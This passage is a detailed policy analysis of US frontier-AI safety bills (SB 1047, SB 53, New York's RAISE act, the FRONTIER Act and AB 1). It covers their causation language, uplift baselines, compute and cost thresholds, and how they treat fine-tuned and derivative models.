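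A developer whose model helped a terrorist would argue that the terrorist broke the chain of causation. "Materially enabled" seems to answer this, because people normally speak of enabling what someone else does. New York's legislators preferred to write a rule, and an early draft of the State Senate's 2025 bill made a developer answerable for another person's act only if the developer's own activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

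The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much more demanding. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm. The other person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities, and it had to be something that a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced. The word "probable" would have caused the most difficulty, because it may be quite likely that someone among several hundred million customers will attempt mass murder, even though no particular customer is likely to.

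The 2026 amendment repealed this rule, and none of the three state laws now has a rule for cases where a criminal's act comes between the developer's conduct and the harm. This gap matters less than it would have under SB 1047, because the state laws mostly require plans and reports. Victims who sue a developer would still rely on ordinary tort law.

The same causal phrase can also work in a developer's favour. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, also defined critical harm as harm "caused or materially enabled" by a frontier model. But this bill, which OpenAI supported, protected developers from liability for such harm if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published certain safety documents. If a court had read "materially enabled" broadly, the protection would have covered more harms, so developers would have wanted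 a broad reading in Illinois even though they would have wanted a narrow one in California.

### Choosing a baseline

To know whether a model made a difference, one has to decide what the attacker would have had without it. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with the model than with the other resources available. A beginner may gain a great deal from a model if the alternative is only a search engine, less if it is a good textbook and a year to study it, and perhaps nothing if it is a cooperative expert. Someone who is already an expert may only save time.

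The most contentious comparison is with other AI models. Under SB 1047's public-information exclusion, a covered model could not count as the alternative source, so a company could not have excused its own covered model by showing that another company's was equally dangerous. A model too small or too cheap for the law to cover could count, and Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that this included every model then in existence.

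Over time, this would have weakened the law, because training costs fall and smaller models catch up with what larger ones could do a year or two earlier. Once someone had published the weights of an uncovered model that gave the same dangerous answers as a covered one, those answers would arguably have become public information. The covered model's developer would then no longer have had to worry about them, even though the model itself hadn't changed. The original bill was less exposed to this problem because it also covered smaller models that performed about as well as the large models of 2024.

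SB 53 avoids the problem by requiring a source "other than a foundation model", and its definition of a foundation model includes general-purpose models of any size. An older chatbot therefore never counts as a public source, and the comparison is only with websites, books and other material that doesn't come from a model. It is unclear whether a model's answer counts once somebody posts it on a website, since a lawyer could argue that the website is a source other than a foundation model. This gap may become serious as such answers make up more of the web.

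There is a good argument for comparing a new model with existing ones. If anyone can already download an equally helpful model, keeping the new one off the market protects nobody. This comparison extends the working group's idea of marginal risk, which compares a model with older tools, to include other AI models.

A moving baseline can miss small increases in risk that add up. Suppose each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by a quarter over the last one. No single release looks very important, but after ten of them the chance is more than nine times what it was. A moving baseline would also put the whole burden on the first company to reach a dangerous ability and let the others follow freely. SB 53's fixed baseline seems better for deciding which dangers a company must study and plan for. It is less suited to deciding whether to block a release, because that decision should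 depend on how much safer the block would make people.

Even under SB 53, a developer could concede that the public-information exclusion doesn't apply and still argue that its model contributed nothing material, because the attacker would have used a rival's model instead. A court would probably be reluctant to agree, because accepting that argument would leave the legislature's words "other than a foundation model" with almost no effect.

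### An example with invented probabilities

Suppose that people with some training in biology try to make a pathogen that would kill hundreds. In 1,000 attempts, we would expect one success with public sources alone, two with an older open-weight model too small for the law to cover, and five with a new covered model.

The new model makes success five times as likely as public sources do, an increase of 0.4 percentage points, and two and a half times as likely as the older model does, an increase of 0.3 points. The developer's lawyers would cite the percentage-point increases and the state's lawyers would cite the ratios, and none of the laws specifies which measure to use.

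The but-for test gives a more definite answer. If everyone who would have succeeded without the new model would also have succeeded with it, then:

share of successes due to the new model = (chance with it − chance without it) ÷ chance with it

This is (0.005 − 0.001) ÷ 0.005, or 80 percent, compared with public sources, and 60 percent compared with the older model. The claimant in a civil case normally has to show that a fact is more likely than not, so after a successful attack the new model would pass the but-for test on either comparison. It would fail the comparison with the older model if that model had given a 1 in 300 chance, because the share would then be only 33 percent. A model passes if it more than doubles the attacker's chance. A real court would also look at evidence about the particular attacker, which could easily outweigh these averages.

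The example now includes a second open-weight model, also below the law's size thresholds, that gives the same 1 in 200 chance as the new one. The table shows whether the new model would probably meet each test under each baseline a court might use.

| Wording | Public sources (1 in 1,000) | Older open-weight model (1 in 500) | Equally good small model (1 in 200) | Baseline that best fits the text |
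|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced: "significantly more difficult" without a covered model | Yes | Probably | No | The older model; the equally good one would itself be a covered model because of its performance |
| SB 1047 as passed: "materially enabled" | Yes | Probably | No | The best uncovered model available |
| New York's 2025 bill: substantial factor, probable and preventable | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not | None given |
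| SB 53 and the laws based on it: "materially contribute" | Yes | Probably | Probably not | Public sources |

Under the baselines that best fit the texts, the new model at first meets the test in SB 53 and in both versions of SB 1047. When the equally good small model appears, the result changes only under SB 1047 as passed. Under New York's law, the result is unclear, mainly because of the word "probable".

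SB 53 also requires the overall risk to be material, which depends on how many people try. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 2 percent with public sources, 4 percent with the older model and nearly 10 percent with the new one. With a single attempt, it is half a percent even with the new model. A developer can try to measure uplift in experiments, but it can't use them to find out how many people want to start an epidemic.

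### Whether developers can foresee misuse

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that nobody could comply with such a law because a general-purpose model has too many possible uses. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) quoted, in its analysis of the bill, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, which complained that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones", including harm caused by other people using the model.

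This objection had some force in April 2024, when the committee heard the bill. The text then had no exclusion for public information, and a developer could avoid the bill's main duties only if it could rule out the possibility of a hazardous capability. The committee also had doubts about the bill's clarity. It accepted that reasonableness is a common standard in tort law but was concerned that the word appeared in so many of the bill's definitions.

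The objection is much weaker against the bill's final version. The model had to have materially enabled a very large harm, not just appeared somewhere in a criminal's plans. The bill banned a release only if the risk was "unreasonable", and it required developers to take reasonable care over their safeguards. A company that had tested seriously for the known dangers would not normally have broken that duty by missing a use that no competent person would have thought of. SB 53 addresses the objection in its definition, which covers only foreseeable risks.

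Reasonable care wasn't a new burden either. As the committee noted, California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. But frontier model development has no settled practice, unlike surgery or bridge building. Under SB 1047, courts would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If the whole industry was careless, that last comparison would have made a careless company look normal, although none of these considerations was conclusive under the bill.

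## Which models are covered

American legislators have mostly used a minimum amount of training compute, usually 10^26 operations, to define which models a law covers. The figure is older than SB 1047. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already copied the number.

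### Why legislators count operations

Legislators want to regulate dangerous abilities, and the amount of computation used in training is only a stand-in for them. It is useful mainly because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when it chooses the size of the model, gathers the text and reserves the chips. The developer can't test the model's abilities until it has done at least some of the training. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began, so its measure had to be one that a developer could estimate by then.

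That estimate uses a rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token, often written C = 6ND. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the weight and token counts. The largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. To reach 10^26 operations with a model of the same size, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens.

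The laws count the operations that computers actually perform, so for a model that uses only some of its weights at a time, the count should include only the weights in use. Including every weight can make a model seem to exceed the threshold when it doesn't. Suppose a developer trains a model with two trillion weights, of which it uses 100 billion for each token, on 15 trillion tokens. Counting every weight gives 1.8 × 10^26 operations, well above the American threshold. Counting only the weights in use gives the correct figure of 9 × 10^24, less than a tenth of the threshold.

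Compute is also fairly easy to check from inside a company. An auditor who knows how many chips ran, for how long and at what speed can estimate the total and compare it with the formula's result. Checking is harder for outsiders, because most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models or their training data.

A compute threshold is useful only if compute is related to ability. Researchers have found since about 2020 that a model's average error in predicting text falls quite regularly as developers train with more compute, and models that predict text better tend to do better at a wide range of other tasks. The link is much weaker for any particular ability, so nobody can tell from a figure of 10^26 operations whether a model could help someone make a virus.

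### SB 1047's changing definition

Wiener's first version of the bill covered models based on either compute or expected performance. The California Legislature's February 2024 text included any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) commonly used for leading models. A model that fell short on one benchmark still counted if it was "of otherwise similar general capability".

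This definition would have kept up with technical progress, because the bill would still have covered an equally able model built with a tenth of the compute. But nobody knew what level of performance the definition referred to. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the bill's June hearing, put the training compute of the most advanced models of the time at roughly a tenth of 10^26. Developers would have had to guess how a model ten times larger than any in existence would score, and then guess before training whether their own would match it.

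The definition would also have covered more developers every year, because cheaper training would have let start-ups and eventually universities build something equivalent to the best models of 2024. Covering them is sensible if such a model is dangerous, since cheaper training doesn't make it safer, but hard to defend if the model turns out to be harmless.

By June the legislators had dropped the comparison with benchmarks and added a minimum cost. To be covered, a new model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A separate, lower threshold applied to fine-tuning. The committee used the cost requirement to reassure small companies, pointing out that only "future legislative action" could change it.

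According to the same analysis, the compute figure is a weak indicator of whether a model could cause a critical harm. The analysis described such harm from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, as possible but unlikely. It raised the possibility that a model trained with 10^25 operations could one day cause critical harm as data and designs improved, but also that models trained with 10^26 could prove completely harmless. In that case, testing them rigorously would make little sense once models a thousand times larger existed.

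### When the cost test and the compute test disagree

A model had to pass both tests to be covered, and they don't always agree. The compute test is about the number of operations, while the cost test also depends on the price of chips:

training cost = (operations ÷ useful operations per chip-hour) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip in 2024, could in theory perform about 10^15 operations per second in the number format most developers used. Large training runs typically achieved around 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At this speed, one chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. A developer with 30,000 chips would need a little over three months.

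At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million, so SB 1047 would have covered the model. Below about $1.44 per chip-hour, the run costs less than $100 million, and the bill would not have covered the model, even though its abilities would be the same.

The $2 hourly price is realistic for the period. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek used it to estimate that training its V3 model cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The training took about 2.8 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Prices vary with the length of the contract and can rise when chips are scarce.

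Better chips can bring the run's cost below the threshold even if rental prices don't fall. If a newer chip did twice as much useful work and rented for $2.50 an hour, the run would cost about $87 million. The cost depends on the price per operation, which better chips have pushed down over the long run.

The California Legislature anticipated some obvious ways around the test. The final bill used average market prices for cloud computing, so a company that owned its chips couldn't claim that the training run had cost only the electricity. It also fixed the price at the start of training, so a model wouldn't stop being covered because chips became cheaper partway through. But the bill let the developer make the assessment itself, as long as it was reasonable, and the developer might well have had some choice about which chips and type of rental contract to use in the comparison.

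The $100 million threshold would also have risen with inflation from 2026, while the cost of computing probably fell. After five years of 3 percent inflation, the threshold would have been about $116 million, and a 10^26 model trained at the speed above would not have been covered at any price below $1.67 per chip-hour.

The cost test would also have limited how many models regulators could add by lowering the compute threshold. Starting in 2027, SB 1047 would have let a state agency change that threshold, but not the $100 million minimum cost. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would have added only models between 7.2 × 10^25 and 10^26. At $1 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 1.44 × 10^26 operations, so lowering the threshold would have added no models.

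The committee noted that if training a 10^26-operation model came to cost less than $100 million, and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm, the legislature might have to change the figure. So the cost threshold, which was supposed to reassure start-ups, would also have weakened the law over time. Whether that was a defect depends on whether the law should cover dangerous models or only the most expensive ones.

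### From the cost of a model to the size of a company

SB 53 dropped the minimum training cost and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, but it also counts some later training as well as the original run. Any company above the threshold, whatever its revenue, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a fairly brief transparency report for each new model. A company that also has more than $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, is a "large frontier developer" and must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk.

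An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. By September 2025, the threshold in the bill was $500 million. Revenue has even less to do with danger than compute does, and mainly shows whether a company can afford lawyers and a safety team.

The federal FRONTIER Act has three tiers of developer. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a frontier model is a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on a broad data set, designed to produce general output and adaptable to many tasks. A developer is in the large tier if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion developing AI. The very large tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least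 $10 billion in spending. Only developers in this tier must let a licensed outside organisation continuously assess their safety measures.

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, told Ripon Advance that it focused "only on the handful of companies" developing the most advanced AI (*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

The revenue tests miss well-funded laboratories that have no revenue. For example, a laboratory might have raised $5 billion from investors, spend $2 billion a year and have trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, but have no product and therefore no revenue. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would both treat it as an ordinary frontier developer, because their higher tiers require revenue. SB 1047 would have applied in full, since its only financial test was the cost of the training run. Such a laboratory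 may be unusually risky, because it can use a powerful model internally for a long time before customers or outside researchers see it.

Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes AB 1, a California bill from December 2026 that would strengthen SB 53 and close the gap with a spending threshold. The bill's strictest duties would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever they earn.

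AB 1 would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 (Mowshowitz, *RTFB*, 2026). A companion bill, SB 27, would limit how quickly the largest developers can use AI to build better AI. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), those limits would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model above 10^25.

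The European Union already uses 10^25, but as the point above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its abilities, its training data and how many people and businesses use it. This makes the European rule less likely to become outdated than the American ones, although a small developer with a popular model can't be entirely sure whether the rule covers it.

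| Law or bill | Training compute | Money test | What the money test decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced (February 2024) | More than 10^26, or similar performance | None | – |
| SB 1047 as passed (August 2024) | More than 10^26 | Training run costs more than $100 million | Whether the bill covers the model |
| SB 53 (in force 2026) | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Whether the developer needs a full framework |
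| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 presumed to pose systemic risk; the Commission can add others | None | – |
| FRONTIER Act (introduced July 2026) | More than 10^26 | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending; or more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Which of the higher tiers applies |
| AB 1 (introduced December 2026) | More than 10^25 | More than $100 million a year in frontier research and development | Whether the strictest duties apply |

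Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill also used 10^25. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to the threshold, warning that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). But a law with a low threshold can still be weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the same draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, whose threshold is ten times higher.

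### How well compute tracks danger

When SB 1047 was before the legislature, no known model had reached 10^26 operations. By October 2025, outside analysts estimated that a few had, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI, and other large developers were likely to follow soon (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The research group Epoch AI had by then identified more than 30 models above 10^25. So in 2025 the higher threshold would have covered a few models and the lower one roughly a few dozen, many of them from the same companies. Sacks was warning about what would happen later, though his warning looks exaggerated as a description of 2025.

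As chips become cheaper and companies spend more, more developers cross any fixed compute threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, calls this "scope creep". But developers also find ways to get the same ability from less compute, so some models stay below the threshold even though they are as capable as the largest earlier models.

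Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that algorithms have often become twice as efficient every 16 months. If that continues, a fixed compute threshold will miss new models that are as powerful as older ones it covers. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold in about four and a half years.

The rate may well be faster for language models. The 16-month doubling comes from a 2020 OpenAI study of programs that classify images. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed falls tenfold in a little over two years, so a developer could match a 10^26-operation model from the autumn of 2025 with about 10^25 operations by early 2028.

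This matters less for the leading companies, which tend to use better algorithms to build more capable models rather than to shrink their training runs. The first model to reach a new and dangerous ability will therefore probably be large, and a compute threshold should cover it. The threshold is much less likely to cover models from companies that reach the same ability a year or two later, and those models may be no less dangerous to the public.

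DeepSeek shows that a strong developer behind the frontier can stay out of scope. Its V3 model has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. DeepSeek's later models were still below California's threshold in October 2025. The Carnegie Endowment notes that US government testers had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

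This criticism of the threshold is fair, but it is about safeguards more than ability. A model that tries to answer every dangerous question isn't much of a threat if its answers are wrong. A model is worrying when it is both capable and poorly safeguarded, and compute can only help to show whether it is capable.

A model's ability also depends on how much computation it uses after training. Since late 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, and longer reasoning often gives a better answer. At roughly two operations per weight for each token, a model using 100 billion weights would need about 2 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer, and a hundred times as many if it first produced 99,000 tokens of reasoning. These operations don't count towards the 10^26 threshold, because the laws count only training. SB 53 does count the additional training that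 teaches a model to reason this way, as long as the developer applies it to the same model.

Small specialised models pose a different problem because they can fall far below the compute threshold. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, learned from the DNA of many species and can generate new sequences. Training its 40 billion weights on about 9 trillion letters of DNA took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2 percent of the California threshold. Its developers excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data because they were concerned about misuse.

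A model like this would probably fall outside SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act even if it were 50 times larger, since both cover only general-purpose models. SB 1047 had no such limit, but the model would still have had to cost more than $100 million to be covered. Biden's executive order addressed this problem by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. None of the later American laws has copied this, which is surprising because biological weapons feature prominently in their definitions of harm.

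California's legislators knew that SB 53 left some models out. In one of the bill's opening findings, as published by AGORA, they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### Newsom's objection and the case for a first filter

Governor Newsom's main objection when he vetoed SB 1047 was to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this focus could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting or for important decisions, and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

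Judging by DeepSeek and Evo 2, the first point has been a good prediction, but it is a less convincing reason for a veto. If small models are dangerous too, the natural remedy is to add them to the law, since exempting the large ones as well makes nobody safer. The worry about false security would be a good reason for a veto only if the bill had led people to drop other precautions, and there is little evidence either way.

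The second point fits other kinds of AI law better. A program that screens job applicants is risky because of what an employer uses it for. But someone who wants a model's help with a nerve agent will use it for that regardless of the intended use its developer describes.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold, so his objection to size as a measure applies equally to that law. SB 53's duties are lighter, so a mistake about which models to cover burdens developers less. This probably did more to persuade him than the change in scope.

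The expert group he had convened after the veto took a more favourable view of compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats thresholds as imperfect but necessary. The group considered compute the most attractive measure based on cost, but recommended combining it with other measures for most purposes. It also liked the idea of thresholds based on test results or on a model's actual effects, though these are harder to apply. It was sceptical of general measures of a company's size, so SB 53's revenue test partly departs from its advice.

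The best defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to work as a first filter. On this view, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations deserves a closer look but isn't necessarily dangerous, and tests then show which models need strong safeguards. The developer of a harmless large model has to do some testing and paperwork, but this costs little compared with a training run that took tens of millions of chip-hours.

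This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, but it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, which are never tested. The first filter should therefore be set low, with initial duties light enough for the extra developers to meet. AB 1 partly does this by combining a lower compute threshold with a spending test for its heaviest duties. But even a threshold of 10^25 would not have covered DeepSeek's V3, so the filter would still need the kind of exception that the European Commission has.

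Compute is a cruder first filter than test results, which SB 1047 originally used in part, but it is harder to manipulate. A developer gets test results only after it has trained the model, and it has some reason not to test thoroughly for abilities that would bring it under the law. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly once models begin to score near the maximum.

### Who can change the thresholds

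The thresholds in all these laws need revising, and the laws differ considerably in who does it. Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency would have issued new compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It would have had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as reasonably likely to cause critical harm, along with any federal thresholds and advice from academics, industry and the open-source community. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. If the agency did nothing, the 10^26 threshold would have stayed in force.

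SB 53 gives officials much less power. An earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition, but legislators removed that provision. The Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which have no effect unless the legislature adopts them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis describes the department's role as offering guidance to the legislature.

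According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the department must consider international standards, federal rules and outside advice. It must also consider how complex a definition is, whether developers can tell that it applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These are sensible requirements for a legal definition, but they favour simple numbers. A measure based on dangerous abilities would follow the risk more closely but do worse on nearly every requirement.

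The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and it does not appear to have published them yet. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026 by Scott Singer and his coauthors, still treated which companies to cover as an open question for California.

The state's Government Operations Agency has moved faster. That month it published its own proposals, including baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, according to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The release gives no compute threshold for these standards. If "all AI companies" is meant literally, developers would have duties regardless of size, which would largely address the objection in Newsom's veto message.

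The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, solely to decide whether an increase is warranted. Any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

This restriction is hard to reconcile with the bill's requirement that the Under Secretary set thresholds that include the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Cheaper hardware can justify raising a threshold, because it brings more developers over it. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower it, because smaller training runs can then produce the same dangerous abilities. An official who concluded that models trained with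 3 × 10^25 operations could now help with a biological weapon would have to ask Congress to change the law.

Allowing the Under Secretary only to raise the threshold has two advantages. Companies can plan large investments without worrying that an official will suddenly bring them under the law, and legislators don't have to trust an agency with the power to expand its own reach. But the Under Secretary could not lower an outdated threshold that was too high and left dangerous models outside the law. That is a more serious mistake than setting the threshold too low, which mainly wastes some developers' time.

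The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new statute, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It can also designate a single model without changing the threshold. No American official has an equivalent power under any of the state laws, so a small model that turned out to be dangerous would not be covered by them until a legislature acted.

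## Copies, fine-tuned versions and combinations under SB 1047

A compute threshold applies to a model based on the size of its original training run, but the version that causes harm may be a copy modified by someone else. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, teaches it to refuse questions about making pathogens, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them, spends a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning that removes the refusals, and posts the result online, where a terrorist finds it. If the law covers only the company's own version, the company can point out that the model it released refused such questions, and the stranger has used far too little compute to be covered.

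A law that covers every copy of a covered model, including changed ones, is too broad. It would apply to a hospital that fine-tunes the model on clinical notes and to a student who connects it to a calendar. Neither can run biological weapons tests or pay for an annual audit, and if the law required them to, they would use a smaller model instead.

California's legislators therefore had to decide which copies should count and who should be responsible for each. The bill tracker FastDemocracy lists twelve versions of SB 1047 between February and September 2024, and the legislators substantially changed their answer three times in that period.

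### The search for a limit

The first version of California's SB 1047 defined a "derivative model" broadly, as any modified or unmodified copy of an AI model, or a combination of one with other software, unless it was "entirely independently trained". It defined a "developer" as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, except for listed groups such as end users, computing clusters and people who build applications on other companies' models.

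Most of the duties fell on the developer of the original model. If the developer couldn't rule out a hazardous capability, it had to put reasonable safeguards in place before release to stop people from using the model to make a derivative that caused a critical harm. It also had to set "reasonable requirements" for developers of derivatives, and it had to be able to shut down the model and all copies and derivatives on computers in the possession of "a person", which might have meant the developer or anyone.

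The definition set no limit on how much further training a derivative could receive. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave the example of a second developer training an existing model for ten times as long. About nine-tenths of the training would be the second developer's work, but the result would arguably still be a derivative. The first developer would then be responsible for a model it had contributed little to, and the second would escape most of the bill's requirements. According to the post, courts would probably handle such cases sensibly, but it still proposed that a model should stop being a derivative once the extra training exceeded 25 percent of the original compute or cost. The cost limit was meant to cover developers who spend heavily on better data instead of more compute.

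The 5 June amendments adopted the compute half of this idea. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called it "The Big Fix", although he disliked other changes made that day. He reasoned that below the 25 percent threshold, the original developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences. The original developer also had to give fine-tuners enough information to determine whether they had reached that threshold.

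Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replaced the percentage with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations, so a fine-tuner no longer needed to know how much compute the original model had taken. The limit rose from 25 to 30 percent of the original compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, but fell to 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. For the larger model, responsibility would therefore have passed to the fine-tuner much sooner.

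The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety against that much further training. According to leaked specifications, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI told its customers that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. The committee put that at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million in the original training.

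For a model with a trillion weights, training on 200,000 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 operations, or less than an hour's work for a single H100 chip. The committee's limit was 25 million times as high. Compute is a fairly good guide to who did most of the work on a model, but a poor one to whether a change made the model dangerous. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), which compares possible thresholds for modified models, lists cost as easy to measure but open to gaming, for example by using small amounts of fine-tuning to remove safeguards. It also lists an alternative that SB 1047 never used for fine-tuning, which is to look at the type of change, such as whether someone has altered the model's safety features.

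The committee also closed two loopholes. Derivatives had been exempt from most of the bill, even when they belonged to the original developer, so a company could have copied its own model to different machines and claimed the exemption. The committee made developers responsible for both covered models and their derivatives. The definition of "developer" had also excluded computing clusters, so a company that bought a cluster to train its models might have argued that it was not a developer. The committee redefined a developer as whoever performs the initial training.

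### What the final bill counted as a derivative

The text that the California Legislature passed in August had four kinds of covered model derivative:

- an unmodified copy, such as the same weights on somebody else's server
- a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", such as access to a web browser or the removal of a filter that blocked dangerous answers
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million
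- a copy combined with other software, such as a customer-service program

All four kinds of derivative started from a copy of the covered model's weights, so a new model trained only on that model's answers was not a derivative.

Fine-tuning that used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million produced a new covered model. Whoever did the fine-tuning became a developer with the full set of duties, starting with having a safety and security protocol in place before the fine-tuning began. Mowshowitz took this to mean that responsibility for the resulting model passed from the original developer to the fine-tuner. That is broadly right, but the original developer's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way, so the developer could not have ignored large fine-tuning runs altogether when deciding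 whether to publish the weights.

Wiener added the $10 million condition in August to reassure people who adapt open-weight models. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that anyone who spent less than this on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer. No agency could lower this figure or the $100 million minimum for new models, so small companies would be protected even if a future agency set the compute limit very low.

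At 2024 prices, the $10 million condition made no difference to who became a developer, because anyone who reached the compute limit would already have spent far more. Using the cost formula from the previous section, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which cost $42 million at $2 each. The condition would have excluded someone only if the price had fallen below 48 cents per chip-hour.

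Only a fine-tuner's own work counted toward the limits. Calvin pointed out that a downloaded model may have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before its release, and that it would be unfair to count this against the next person. Some people worried that companies could split a large run among themselves to stay below the limit, but Calvin and Mowshowitz both answered that courts recognize such tricks. The bill's own text supports their answer, since it defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". But if three unconnected companies had each fine-tuned the model in turn and stayed below the limit, none of them would have been a developer, even if their total was well over it.

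### Control over copies

Several of the original developer's duties covered every derivative, including copies it had never seen. Others stopped at derivatives "controlled by the developer".

| Duty of the original developer | The covered model | Derivatives it controlled | Derivatives outside its control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol before training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testing procedure for unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
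| Assessment before release of whether the model could enable a critical harm | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Reasonable care over safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable care to make actions traceable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on use or release if the risk was unreasonable | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a reason not to release the original |
| Protection against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | Yes | Yes | No |
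| Ability to shut down | Yes, if it controlled the model | Yes | No |
| Reports of safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer can't release or withhold a copy that belongs to someone else, but the release ban covered such copies indirectly. Before publishing a model's weights, the developer had to consider what other people's derivatives might do, and it could not publish the weights if those derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

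The shutdown duty had worried open-weight developers since February, because nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have downloaded. By June the committee had limited the duty to derivatives under the developer's control. The committee told the open-source community that they could "rest easy", since the models people download would not contain a kill switch. Mowshowitz thought this change was a concession that weakened the bill, because open-weight models that turn out to be dangerous are the hardest to stop.

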